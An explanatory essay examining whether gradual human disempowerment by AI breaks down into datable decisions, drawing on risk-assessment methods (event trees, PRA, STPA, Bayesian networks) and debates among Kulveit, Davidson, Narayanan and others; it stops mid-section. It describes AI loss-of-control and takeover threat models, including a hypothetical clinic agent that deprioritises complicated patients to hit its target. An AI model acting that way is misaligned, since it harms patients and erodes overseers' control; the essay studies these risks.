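# Does gradual loss of human control to AI break down into separate decisions?

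## What is gradual disempowerment, and what would count as a decision?

Gradual disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over economies, states and culture through many steps, without a sudden seizure of power. The idea belongs to research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), where older scenarios mostly involve a machine, or a person using one, quickly taking control. In gradual disempowerment, firms, ministries and households hand work to AI systems because the systems do it better or more cheaply, until people have little say in how their own societies run.

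*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) set out the thesis at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues. By October 2026 the thesis had reached general news coverage, with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* quoting a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem".

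Critics reply that this kind of erosion consists of things people do, such as dropping an approval step, widening a software agent's permissions, or waiving a rule. If they are right, an analyst can treat the scenario much like an industrial accident, listing the events and assigning each a probability. Otherwise, risk models built from events will tend to miss it. The dispute is hard to settle while "disempowerment" and "decision" are loosely defined, so this section defines them first.

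### The six claims

The thesis of Kulveit and colleagues comes down to six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures at present serve human preferences fairly well, and nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought in order to function, which gives people leverage they rarely have to use on purpose.
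3. AI that replaces this labour and thought weakens both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. Economic power shapes culture and politics, and changes in culture and politics alter the economy in turn, so a loss of influence in one can deepen the loss in the others.
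6. The losses could add up to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence over the systems that society depends on, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody had planned it.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that states treat people well partly because they need them. A government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its population healthy, educated and in work, whatever its ministers think of the public. An army made up of people can refuse to fire on a crowd. If software earns the revenue and machines do the policing, elections can continue, but the government has much less need of the people who vote in them. It is hard to judge how much of states' decent behaviour comes from this dependence and how much from votes and courts, because no large society has ever run without human labour. Kulveit and colleagues support the claim with mechanisms rather than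 measurements, and readers who think states behave decently mainly because of laws and elections will find the conclusion less alarming.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that humans could lose control of the future even if every AI faithfully followed its operators' goals. His personal estimate of the probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, was 70–80%.

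Human influence rises and falls all the time, so the end state also needs a careful definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilisation could fail, describes a world where people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost meaningful influence over its direction. It places effective human agency on a conceptual scale from 0 to 1 and sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost their influence, and they have no realistic way to regain it. A low score at one moment meets only the first condition. The analysis also notes that formal authority can survive after effective influence has gone. A parliament might keep all its formal powers while something else determines the outcomes, so a complete record of who holds authority could still leave out who has influence.

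### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had already drawn a related contrast in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). The conventional view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, is that abrupt, large-scale events kill everyone or cause an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller and less severe disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which look minor individually but together change the climate.

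Under the decisive hypothesis, a single superintelligent system causes damage that reaches every part of society and accelerates at once. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems each do local harm, which spreads through particular clusters of institutions, and the disruptions amplify one another over time. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Years of manipulation, data theft, surveillance and job losses have left markets unstable and the public distrustful. Then an AI-driven cyberattack causes blackouts on three continents, the markets collapse, and distrusted governments cannot organise a response.

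The scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe can run to its end without the cyberattack or any similar breakdown. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, groups them as gradual scenarios and says both assume that AI progress continues without interruption. They differ on the question of decisions, though, because Kasirzadeh's path ends in an event that can be dated, and the path that Kulveit and colleagues describe may not. Even Kasirzadeh's trigger may explain less than it seems to, since a society so fragile that a modest shock can topple it would probably have fallen to some other shock a little later.

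Many of the harms in the 2040 story, such as deepfakes and stolen databases, also involve no handover of authority. If "decision" were defined broadly enough to include every harmful incident, the critics' claim would be true but not very informative.

### What counts as a decision event

A narrower definition is more useful. A decision event is an act or recorded choice, with an actor and a date, that changes who or what has authority over a function. Three plain examples:

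- Insurers across a whole sector stop requiring a claims handler to approve small payouts, and software pays them directly. The approval was a human sign-off, meaning a requirement that a person approve an action before it takes effect.
- A company gives a purchasing agent, until then able only to suggest orders, the power to place them up to a set limit.
- A regulator grants an operator a waiver from the rule that a person must supervise each automated vehicle.

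In each case, someone could point to a document and say who held the authority the day before and who, or what, held it the day after.

People often lose influence without any such document. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies an AI that can only give advice. Its influence grows as the user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers help cause that change. The user keeps every formal power throughout, and authority isn't transferred on any particular day. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams win on efficiency while their output drifts away from the values that people working alone would express, important work will drift from those values too, even though people are still involved in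 it. A critic could correctly answer that somebody chose to adopt the assistant on a particular date, but that person chose a source of advice, and the influence came later.

### Initiating events and event trees

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and spacecraft break accidents down into strictly defined events. The first is the initiating event, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary entry *Event tree* defines as "a challenge to plant operation". An event tree is a diagram that branches from this event according to whether each safety system works or fails, and every path ends in either a safe recovery or damage to the reactor core. The NRC's *Top event* places the systems needed to keep the plant safe across the top of the diagram. Engineers multiply along a path to find how likely it is. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the pump then fails one time in 100, and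 after that the operator misses the backup valve one time in 10, this path leads to damage once in a million years. The textbook chapter *Event trees* recommends the method most for accidents that have to get past several safeguards, and it says a tree can include interventions by human operators.

A human sign-off fits this picture well because it is a branch at which a person either catches an error or misses it. Removing a sign-off fits less well because it takes that branch out of the tree, leaving one fewer safeguard against every later error. Some decision events therefore change the diagram that an analyst would use to assess the next accident.

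### Four things that "decomposes into decisions" can mean

Someone who says that gradual disempowerment decomposes into decisions may be making any of four claims, and each supplies a test for a single step:

- The claim may concern the record. Afterwards, an investigator could name the step, with its actor and its date. Such a step is *datable*.
- It may concern forecasting. An analyst could have put the step on a list before it happened. Such a step is *foreseeable*.
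- It may concern evidence. Learning which way the step went shifts the probability of the outcome. Such a step is *informative*.
- It may concern control. Had the step gone the other way, the outcome would not have come about. Such a step is *decisive*.

This division is the reference's own, but engineering has a similar one. ISO's *Space systems* (2019) is the international standard for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in space programmes. In PRA, analysts list accident scenarios and give each a likelihood and a consequence. The standard defines an event's "risk contribution" as the fall in the probability of the bad outcome when the analyst assumes that the event does not occur. An event with a large risk contribution is informative in a strong sense, and one whose absence would reduce the probability to zero is decisive. Kasirzadeh uses "decisive" for sudden catastrophes, but in the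 four tests it can apply to a step that nobody noticed at the time, if the outcome depended on it.

Different people need different tests. A court or a historian can do a lot with datable steps alone. A risk modeller has to list the steps in advance, so they must be foreseeable and informative. Anyone who hopes to stop the process at a single point needs a decisive step. Showing that someone signed off on every step does not show that someone could have stopped the process, though the two claims are easy to confuse.

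### A hospital drops a signature

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system drafts routine prescriptions, mostly repeat orders for things like blood-pressure tablets, and a doctor signs each one before the pharmacy fills it. On 3 March, the hospital's medicines committee votes to stop requiring the signature. From then on, the system's routine orders go straight to the pharmacy.

The step is easy to date because the minutes record the committee, the day and the function. In a variant of the story, the committee never meets and the rule stays in force, but over two years the doctors go from reading each order to clicking through forty at a time. The patients lose about as much protection, but an investigator would find no particular step to date.

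Such a decision can also be foreseen, but only in general terms. Once software drafts prescriptions, any list of likely decisions would include "the hospital stops requiring a signature on routine ones." It is much harder to predict which hospital will do this, in which year, and how broadly it will define "routine." If the pharmacy adds antibiotics to the routine category in June and sedatives the year after, the entry stays accurate but now describes a far larger transfer of authority than the analyst had in mind. Similar shifts could go unnoticed elsewhere. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that subtle decreases in human control may escape detection until people have already ceded authority, and adds that even within military AI, no formal framework clearly defines the concept.

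The vote is highly informative about whether a patient here will receive a wrong dose that a doctor would have caught, but only slightly informative about whether people in this country will permanently lose control over how medicine treats them. In an invented example, an analyst gives the national outcome a 10% chance over thirty years, and gives the committee a one in three chance of dropping the signature. If the committee drops it, she raises her estimate to 10.2%; if the committee keeps it, she lowers her estimate to 9.9%. (Weighted by their chances, the two figures average to the original 10%, as they must.) The step passes the test, but the two estimates differ by only 0.3 percentage points. The committee may not cause all of that difference, because its vote is also a sign of what other hospitals are about to do. The ISO measure, which recalculates the probability as if the event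 had not happened, is meant to isolate the part that depends on the event itself.

Suppose that thirty years have passed and the national outcome has come about. In this story, a March vote to keep the signature would not have prevented it. Several hundred other hospitals dropped theirs within a few years under the same cost pressure, and this committee would have faced the question again at its next budget. The vote therefore fails the last test, although it has a date and an actor, an analyst could have listed it, and it moved her estimate a little.

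An invented case can show that the tests sometimes give different answers, but not how often they do so in practice. Whether a step is decisive depends heavily on whether the process has thresholds, and Kulveit and colleagues list the search for tipping points, beyond which human influence becomes critically compromised, among their research priorities. Suppose the country's medical schools stopped teaching doctors to prescribe once nine in ten hospitals had dropped the signature. The vote that took the total past nine in ten might then be decisive, but that committee could not tell its own vote from the hundreds before it. Whether a vote is decisive also depends on which outcome is being considered. The vote on 3 March may well have been decisive for the one patient who received the wrong dose in April.

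## What does an event-based risk model need from a scenario?

Event-based risk models rest on a definition from the early years of nuclear risk assessment. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that anyone who asks about a risk is asking what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. One answer to all of this is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p*, and a measure *x* of the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

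R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick kept probability and damage separate because multiplying them loses information. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths gives the same product as one certain death, but hardly anyone would treat the two alike.

A triplet can describe gradual disempowerment even though it would happen at most once, so nobody can count how often it occurs. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge. On their account, someone who gives a one-off event a 10% probability is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 100 or lower from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. The probability can still be unreliable if the evidence behind it is thin, as it is for gradual disempowerment.

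Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 report that first applied event trees on a large scale, argued that a finite analysis can't cover an infinite list of possible accidents, so the worst scenario may be one that nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by proposing a category called "other", which would be given a probability like everything else on the list. They noted that there is always some evidence for estimating that probability, because nothing in the category has happened yet. In a later conference paper, Garrick still named incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis.

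The absence of past cases is also weaker evidence when the process is slow. Operators would notice a wrecked reactor, but a loss of influence could continue for ten years before anyone agreed that it had begun.

### Cutting a history into scenarios

Each scenario on such a list is a category. Kaplan and Garrick's example is "pipe break", which covers breaks of many sizes, each with slightly different damage. A finite list therefore approximates a continuous range of possibilities in steps.

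Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, described the same idea geometrically. The planned operation of a system is a path through the space of its possible states. A risk scenario leaves that path at an initiating event and continues to an end state. Analysts can search forwards from initiating events, which produces event trees, or backwards from end states, which produces fault trees. They can also start in the middle and work both ways.

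Kaplan advises analysts to begin by describing the planned path very clearly. This is fairly easy for a reactor but not for the spread of AI through an economy, because the plan may be to use AI wherever it does the work better, and firms and ministries could follow that plan exactly and still lose their influence. There would then be no departure from the plan to count as an initiating event. An analyst can instead choose another baseline, such as "doctors keep effective authority over prescribing", so that the hospital committee's vote to drop the signature counts as a departure. But a colleague who chose a different baseline would find different initiating events.

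Risk analysts have run into a version of this problem in ordinary engineering. The theory of scenario structuring, the part of their field that deals with finding scenarios, contains several methods. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, acknowledged that these methods can give different sets of scenarios for the same problem. They called this awkward in concept but harmless in practice, and revised the definition of risk so that any list only approximates a "true" set belonging to the problem itself. In other words, the analyst divides a continuous range of possible histories into a finite number of classes, and can divide it in more than one way.

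Anyone can therefore divide any history into events. In the hospital where the committee never votes and the doctors slowly stop reading the orders they sign, an analyst could define an event as the day on which median reading time falls below five seconds. This event has a date, and the analyst could have listed it beforehand. But it isn't a decision event, because nobody did anything in particular that day, and a threshold of six seconds would have worked just as well. Critics who show only that gradual disempowerment consists of events have therefore shown very little. A division into events is useful for a risk model only if it helps to estimate the outcome.

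### What makes a cut useful

An event tree needs end states that people can recognise. Engineers can inspect a reactor core and agree on whether it is damaged. Permanent disempowerment is harder to recognise because it depends partly on whether people could regain their influence in the future. A modeller can substitute something observable, for example that the government could no longer keep paying benefits through a month with its AI systems switched off. This makes the model workable, but its results are then about the substitute rather than permanent disempowerment itself.

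The classes also have to exclude one another, or the analyst will count some histories twice. "Hospitals drop the doctor's signature" and "insurers drop the claims handler's approval" would both happen in many of the same histories, so adding their probabilities overstates the total. The analyst can avoid this by defining classes by combination: only the hospitals, only the insurers, both, or neither. But the number of classes grows quickly. Five sign-offs that an organisation may keep or drop give 32 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. If the order of removal matters, five sign-offs give 326 possible sequences.

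Finally, the probability on each branch has to be conditional on the events before it. In a reactor, the chance that a backup pump fails may be quite different after a flood has disabled the main pump. For gradual disempowerment, this requirement probably matters more than the others.

### Five sign-offs in one agency

In a hypothetical national benefits agency, software drafts every decision. Staff must approve routine payments, large payments, refusals, referrals to fraud investigators, and changes to the software's rules. In the end state, the agency has dropped all five approvals within ten years. For each approval, an analyst estimates a 30% chance that the agency will drop it.

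If the five removals are independent, the analyst raises 0.3 to the fifth power and gets 0.0024, or about 1 in 410. But the removals probably aren't independent. Once the agency stops checking routine payments, it has a year of figures showing savings and few complaints, which makes it easier to argue for ending checks on large payments. After three removals, it has moved most of the people who knew how to check a file to other work. By the fifth, the one remaining approval may look like something the agency forgot to remove. If the chances of each removal, given all the earlier ones, are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.85 and 0.95, the chance of all five is about 0.085, or 1 in 12.

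| Approval removed | Chance if independent | All removals so far | Chance given earlier removals | All removals so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine payments | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Large payments | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Refusals | 0.30 | 0.027 | 0.70 | 0.105 |
| Fraud referrals | 0.30 | 0.0081 | 0.85 | 0.089 |
| Software's rules | 0.30 | 0.0024 | 0.95 | 0.085 |

The probability of losing all five is now about 1 in 12, roughly 35 times higher than if the steps were independent, so nearly all of the risk comes from the dependence between them.

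Each removal can still have an overall chance of 30%, provided that later removals are less likely when the earlier ones didn't happen. (For large payments, a 50% chance after the first removal and a 21.4% chance otherwise average out to 30%.) Experts who considered the approvals one at a time could therefore give five correct answers, and the analyst who multiplied them would still be wrong by a factor of 35. The exact factor depends on invented numbers. If the conditional chance rose to 50% after the first removal and stayed there, the chance of all five removals would be 1.9%, which is still nearly eight times the figure calculated by assuming independence.

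Removals can also go together because they share a cause. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the agency comes under heavy pressure to cut costs. Under that pressure it drops each approval with a probability of 80%; otherwise the probability is about 13%. Each removal again has an overall chance of 30%, and the chance of losing all five is 0.082, almost the same as before. Here the budget pressure makes every removal more likely, but the removals don't affect one another. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern of this kind, in which people respond to the same pressures by making individually reasonable adjustments that loosen several controls on an AI system.

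The two versions produce nearly the same total risk but lead to different advice for a reformer. If each removal makes the next easier, a law that protects the first approval also protects the others to some extent. But if a shared budget drives all the removals, the same law doesn't change the chance that the other four approvals are removed. Importance measures, which engineers use to assign each component a share of the risk, have the same problem.

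The results also depend on how the modeller defines the end state. If it is the loss of all five approvals, keeping any one of them prevents it, so every step is decisive by definition. A modeller could reasonably say instead that the agency has lost control once four of the five are gone. Keeping one particular approval may then make no difference, because the other four could still be lost. The probability of losing control also rises, to 0.031 if the removals are independent and to about 0.18 under the shared budget.

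### How current models of AI risk handle this

Most quantitative work on AI risk has focused on attacks, where the events are easier to define. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying how often someone starts a sequence of events by the probability that the sequence runs to its end and by the harm that results. They choose representative scenarios, break them into parameters, and estimate what the risk would be without AI. They then pick indicators such as benchmark scores, ask experts how each parameter changes with those indicators, and combine the answers by simulation. In their cyber models, the parameters are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage per successful attack.

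An agency that drops an approval isn't attempting anything, so it is hard to say what the frequency term would count. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control, but they explicitly do not claim that it applies to diffuse risks that build through cascading effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market. The replacement of human labour, which Kulveit and colleagues treat as the central mechanism of gradual disempowerment, closely resembles that example.

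*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) introduces a broader framework, "PRA for AI". Assessors start from aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities, knowledge and available tools, and trace causal pathways from these to harms in society. They also work backwards from the harms. Because historical failure data are scarce, they place likelihood and severity in bands that may span an order of magnitude, and they record the assumptions behind each judgement. Wisakanto and colleagues consider fault trees insufficient on their own because an AI system can fail in ways that no diagram of its parts shows.

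The bands are sensible given how little anyone knows, but they do not remove the problem of dependence. With bands that run from 0.001 to 0.01 and from 0.01 to 0.1, the two estimates for the benefits agency fall into different ones. The formula that the framework suggests for likelihood, as Murray and colleagues report it, does at least use conditional probabilities:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

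Its middle term, "misused", fits gradual disempowerment poorly. The agency's managers used the software for its intended purpose, and each removal may have been defensible given the figures they had. An assessor could stretch "misused" to include this, but would then need another way to distinguish harmful adoption from ordinary adoption.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) includes a pathway for gradual loss of control. The hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that humans lose autonomy. In the flowchart, widespread use of AI pushes people out of economically viable jobs until they can't afford basic necessities. Chin also writes that this risk has no single defining event and arises from many agents interacting in non-linear ways. The paper assigns no probabilities.

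The flowchart helps show where a government might step in, for instance by supporting people's incomes, but it is a very coarse model of events. "AI displaces human labour" has no date, could take decades, and combines an enormous number of hiring and purchasing decisions. Chin's historical parallel has the same problem. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, trading algorithms helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off US share values in under half an hour, after a move to automated trading that had taken years. An event tree could start with the large sell order that set off the crash, but it would be much harder to say where a tree for the preceding years should begin.

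A workshop of 22 experts reviewed the state of this work, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sets out what remains unsolved. The paper covers only catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control, so it leaves out labour displacement. It reports that most current models assume that parameters are independent, which modellers can rarely justify. The number of possible correlations also grows quickly, because five parameters form ten pairs and ten form forty-five. Most models are also static, showing one likely pathway against one assumed set of defences.

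A Bayesian network handles some of this. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a probability for each effect given its causes, and it could easily represent the benefits agency. However, it needs many more probabilities when events depend on each other. Five removals that may each depend on all the earlier ones require 31 probabilities, compared with five if the removals are independent. The table above used only five of those 31 because it followed a single path.

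The more serious limitation is that a standard Bayesian network cannot directly represent feedback without extensions, as Jackson and colleagues note, because its arrows cannot form a loop. Kulveit and colleagues' thesis depends on feedback between the economy and politics. A modeller can represent this feedback by giving each variable a separate copy for each year, so that the economy in 2030 affects politics in 2031, which affects the economy in 2032. Jackson and colleagues consider this kind of time indexing technically feasible but warn that it adds many parameters and considerable uncertainty. Models with continuous variables can also represent such loops.

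In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) chose a unit of harm closer to what the critics have in mind. It is the "control-undermining decision", a decision that compromises control of AI systems.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

Some safety engineers object to modelling accidents as chains of events at all. They use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that treats a system as a set of controllers which issue commands and receive feedback. In STPA, an accident happens when this control no longer keeps the system within safe limits. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) explain in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* that the state of the system and its surroundings can lead to a loss even when every part of a control loop works properly. Carlucci and colleagues add that event trees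 assume a clear trigger, which gradual loss of control may not have, and that there is no established way to divide gradual pathways into steps with probabilities.

The benefits agency fits this description. Its software may calculate every payment correctly and its managers may follow every procedure, so an analyst looking for a failed part would find none.

STPA still uses lists, however. Its practitioners go through each command that a controller can give and ask how it could be unsafe. Barrett and colleagues describe four ways: the controller fails to give the command when it is needed, gives it when it isn't needed, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it in force for the wrong length of time. The agency's managers, for example, might never give the command "restore human approval", or might give it only after the experienced staff had left. An analyst can write down both possibilities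 in advance, so a critic can fairly reply that STPA also breaks the scenario into things that someone does or fails to do.

That reply shows that the steps are foreseeable, at least in general terms, but it is weaker on the other tests. A failure to restore an approval has no obvious date, and STPA assigns no probabilities, so the list cannot show how informative or decisive any item is. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts can produce different lists from the same material, and Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick found much the same with older methods. Carlucci and colleagues use another method for hazards that arise from ordinary variation in everyday work, where there is no separate control failure to list.

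STPA also needs a controller whose commands an analyst can examine. The benefits agency has its managers and the hospital has its medicines committee, but an economy in which thousands of firms replace workers at once has no such controller. Barrett and colleagues say their work does not yet fully address systems without a single controller.

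## What is the argument that the erosion consists of choices?

An economy may have no single controller, but every AI system working in it got its powers from somebody. A payments system can move money because a bank gave it access to accounts, and a driverless taxi can carry passengers because a regulator issued a permit. Critics of gradual disempowerment build on this. Spelled out in full, their argument has four steps:

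1. In organisations, people confer authority through acts such as laws, licences, contracts and access rights.
2. An AI system cannot hold authority that no such act gave it or let it keep.
3. A full history of how people lost control to AI would therefore list those acts.
4. Each act on the list could have gone the other way.

If the argument works, people can lose control to AI only by granting it control step by step, and someone could have refused each grant.

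The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to the first two steps in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they reject the idea that a technology determines its own future. They argue that a system has to perform reliably in less important work long before an organisation gives it access to consequential decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. Their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, which gives individuals, firms and governments many chances to step in.

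People have sometimes taken back some of the authority they had given to machines. A regulator revoked the licence of Cruise, a self-driving car company with a weaker safety record than its rival Waymo, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this was a big part of why Cruise fell behind. After the Flash Crash of 2010, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt automated trading when prices move too far.

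In both cases, though, the damage was easy to see and trace to its source. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms cause and regulators have been slow to act. Gradual disempowerment would probably look more like social media. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to keep people in control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. That is a good reason to refuse authority to AI that performs badly, but Kulveit and colleagues worry mostly about AI that performs well.

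The pace of adoption matters too. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. It also disputes that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them, meaning without getting them to pursue what people intend. If adoption is fast, organisations will make many grants of control before they have much of a record to judge by. Each grant would still be a choice, but a less informed one.

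### From authority to influence

The argument is weakest at step 3, where it moves from authority to control. Authority is what a system is permitted to do. Gradual disempowerment is a loss of human influence, and an AI system can gain influence without any new permission.

Two descriptions of AI in ordinary organisations seem to disagree about whether people choose to give up control. SiliconANGLE's *The quiet erosion of agency in the age of AI* (2026) warns that companies lose agency when their staff become passive supervisors of AI, and that this happens "one decision at a time". In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays*, Daniel Rasmus writes that AI is becoming a default source of decisions "even though nobody really agreed to let it." Both could be right about the same company, because a manager who approves a tool that drafts and suggests has not agreed that staff should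 later defer to it.

A defender can reply that the company let the tool keep its influence, which the words "or let it keep" in step 2 do allow. But "letting" often has no date and no particular actor, and on this reading anything that people fail to prevent counts as a choice. So the argument either covers only formal authority and leaves out part of the loss, or covers everything that people let happen and lists many items that are not decision events.

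A single grant of authority can also cover many later choices. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, points out that a driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action. It says that people usually set a goal and some constraints, and the system finds the means. Passi and Singh (2026) make the same point about AI agents in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They add that a small mistake can spread quickly because agents act across many systems at once.

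Suppose a clinic tells an agent to cut waiting times and lets it reschedule appointments. The agent finds that the average wait falls fastest if it moves the complicated patients to the end of the queue. A history of the clinic would contain one signed and dated decision to give the agent this permission, but nobody at the clinic would have chosen to put the complicated patients last. The history would be complete in the sense that step 3 requires, but it would leave out why those patients were put last, which most needed explaining. A risk modeller would have to estimate both how likely the clinic was to give the permission and what the agent was likely to do with it.

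Step 4 is sounder, but it shows only that each act could have gone the other way. The overall outcome might still have been the same, for instance if competition would have forced someone else to do the same thing.

### Resistance and the open door

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises gradual scenarios from a sociological perspective for leaving out collective action. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, and the only feedback is that one loss makes the next one worse. He also expects negative feedback, where harm provokes a reaction that slows or reverses the process. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America demanded rules in 2023 to protect its members from AI.

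Jedlička borrows an image from Alex Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), a book that argues against technological determinism. In this image, technology opens a door, and people decide whether to walk through it. People therefore choose twice, first when they invent something and again when they adopt it. Jedlička adds that people who want to adopt a technology can hire others to invent it.

The image of a doorway works well for some of his own examples. In 1846 the British Parliament passed the Gauge Act, which settled a fight between railway companies over track width. This was a choice with an actor and a date, and it set the direction of a whole industry. It also limited later choices, since anyone who built a railway afterwards had much less freedom to pick a different width. The image works less well for the doctors who gradually stop reading the prescriptions they sign, because they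 never reach a distinct point at which they could stop and think.

The historical evidence that people resist is clearer than the evidence that resistance succeeds. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken because a strike hurts an employer much less if software can replace the workers. They also expect AI-assisted security forces to contain a revolt.

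Jedlička's best answer is that people can react to what they expect AI to do while employers and governments still need them. When such reactions become strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, he calls this a "social singularity". His answer seems plausible, although it depends on enough people recognising a slow process early.

Jedlička's critique helps historians more than risk modellers. A revolution or general strike may be datable and even decisive, but he says such upheavals are notoriously hard to foresee, often even for the people taking part. He also allows that gradual loss of control could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts it. A modeller who accepted this would know that her event tree lacked some important branches without knowing where to add them.

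### Would leaders let it happen?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of notes he describes as very rough, the AI risk researcher Tom Davidson accepts that AI could disempower most people. If human labour loses its value, income will go to those who own capital, and governments will have less reason to look after everyone else. But he doubts that the process would also disempower the people at the top.

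Davidson is thinking of the few dozen people who lead the dominant countries and AI companies. If engineers have solved alignment, these leaders will have truthful AI advisers that can warn them before they lose power. Cooperation is also easier to sustain because there are few of them and they deal with one another repeatedly. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks people can respond to gradual problems as they emerge, with a better understanding than they have today.

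In terms of the four tests, Davidson is arguing that decisive steps would exist. If a few dozen people knew the process was under way and could stop it, letting it continue would be their decision. He also objects to treating every handover as a loss, because a well-aligned AI might make better decisions than people do and leave people with more effective control. A modeller who listed every act of conferral would therefore mix harmful handovers with beneficial ones.

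Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's post that states and large corporations do not work like this. The person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it, and he expects institutions to align their AI systems with their own interests. If a government's AI serves the state in general, the officials end up approving whatever it produces. If it serves the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight that. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AI's goals.

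Kulveit also gave an example of influence that nobody granted. Anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, most of whom have almost no economic power, often influence right-wing political discussion in the United States, including the views of some extremely rich readers. Davidson answered that the comparison is imperfect because people will own the AI systems that produce culture. The example is still a problem for step 3, because a list of laws, contracts and access rights would not explain how those accounts gained their influence.

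Two other co-authors of the original paper, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, joined the discussion. Between them they gave several reasons why leaders might see the danger and fail to stop it:

- Cooperation produces gains, but there is no obviously correct way to divide them, so negotiations can fail.
- A leader might accept a bargain that brings a hundred years of wealth and power, after which an AI takes over. Once some leaders accept, the rest come under pressure to do the same.
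- Leaders already appoint bad advisers and listen to them, so the existence of good advice does not mean that they will take it.

In these replies, the co-authors concede quite a lot to the view that the erosion consists of choices. A leader who accepts the hundred-year bargain is plainly making a decision. But the co-authors reject Davidson's expectation that enough leaders would choose differently.

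Davidson had already tried, in the original post, to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about 20 frontier AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of other firms adapting and selling their models. Customers come to prefer AI systems that play down long-term dangers. Governments would like to make a deal, but each would have to let the other side's AI inspect the code and training data of its own AI, and neither trusts the other's AI to do this. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely on the scale he described.

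Much of the disagreement is about how many people would have to agree to stop the process. A few dozen people could well settle the matter in a meeting. In Davidson's own counter-scenario, hundreds of senior staff, officials and owners would have to agree, across blocs that distrust one another, and it is much harder to identify any step that would have been enough.

### How British monarchs lost power

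In the same discussion, Kulveit pointed out that the British state still does many things in the king's name, although the king has little say in them. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs descends from a line of bodies that began collecting customs in about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of influence over these duties and could spend the money.

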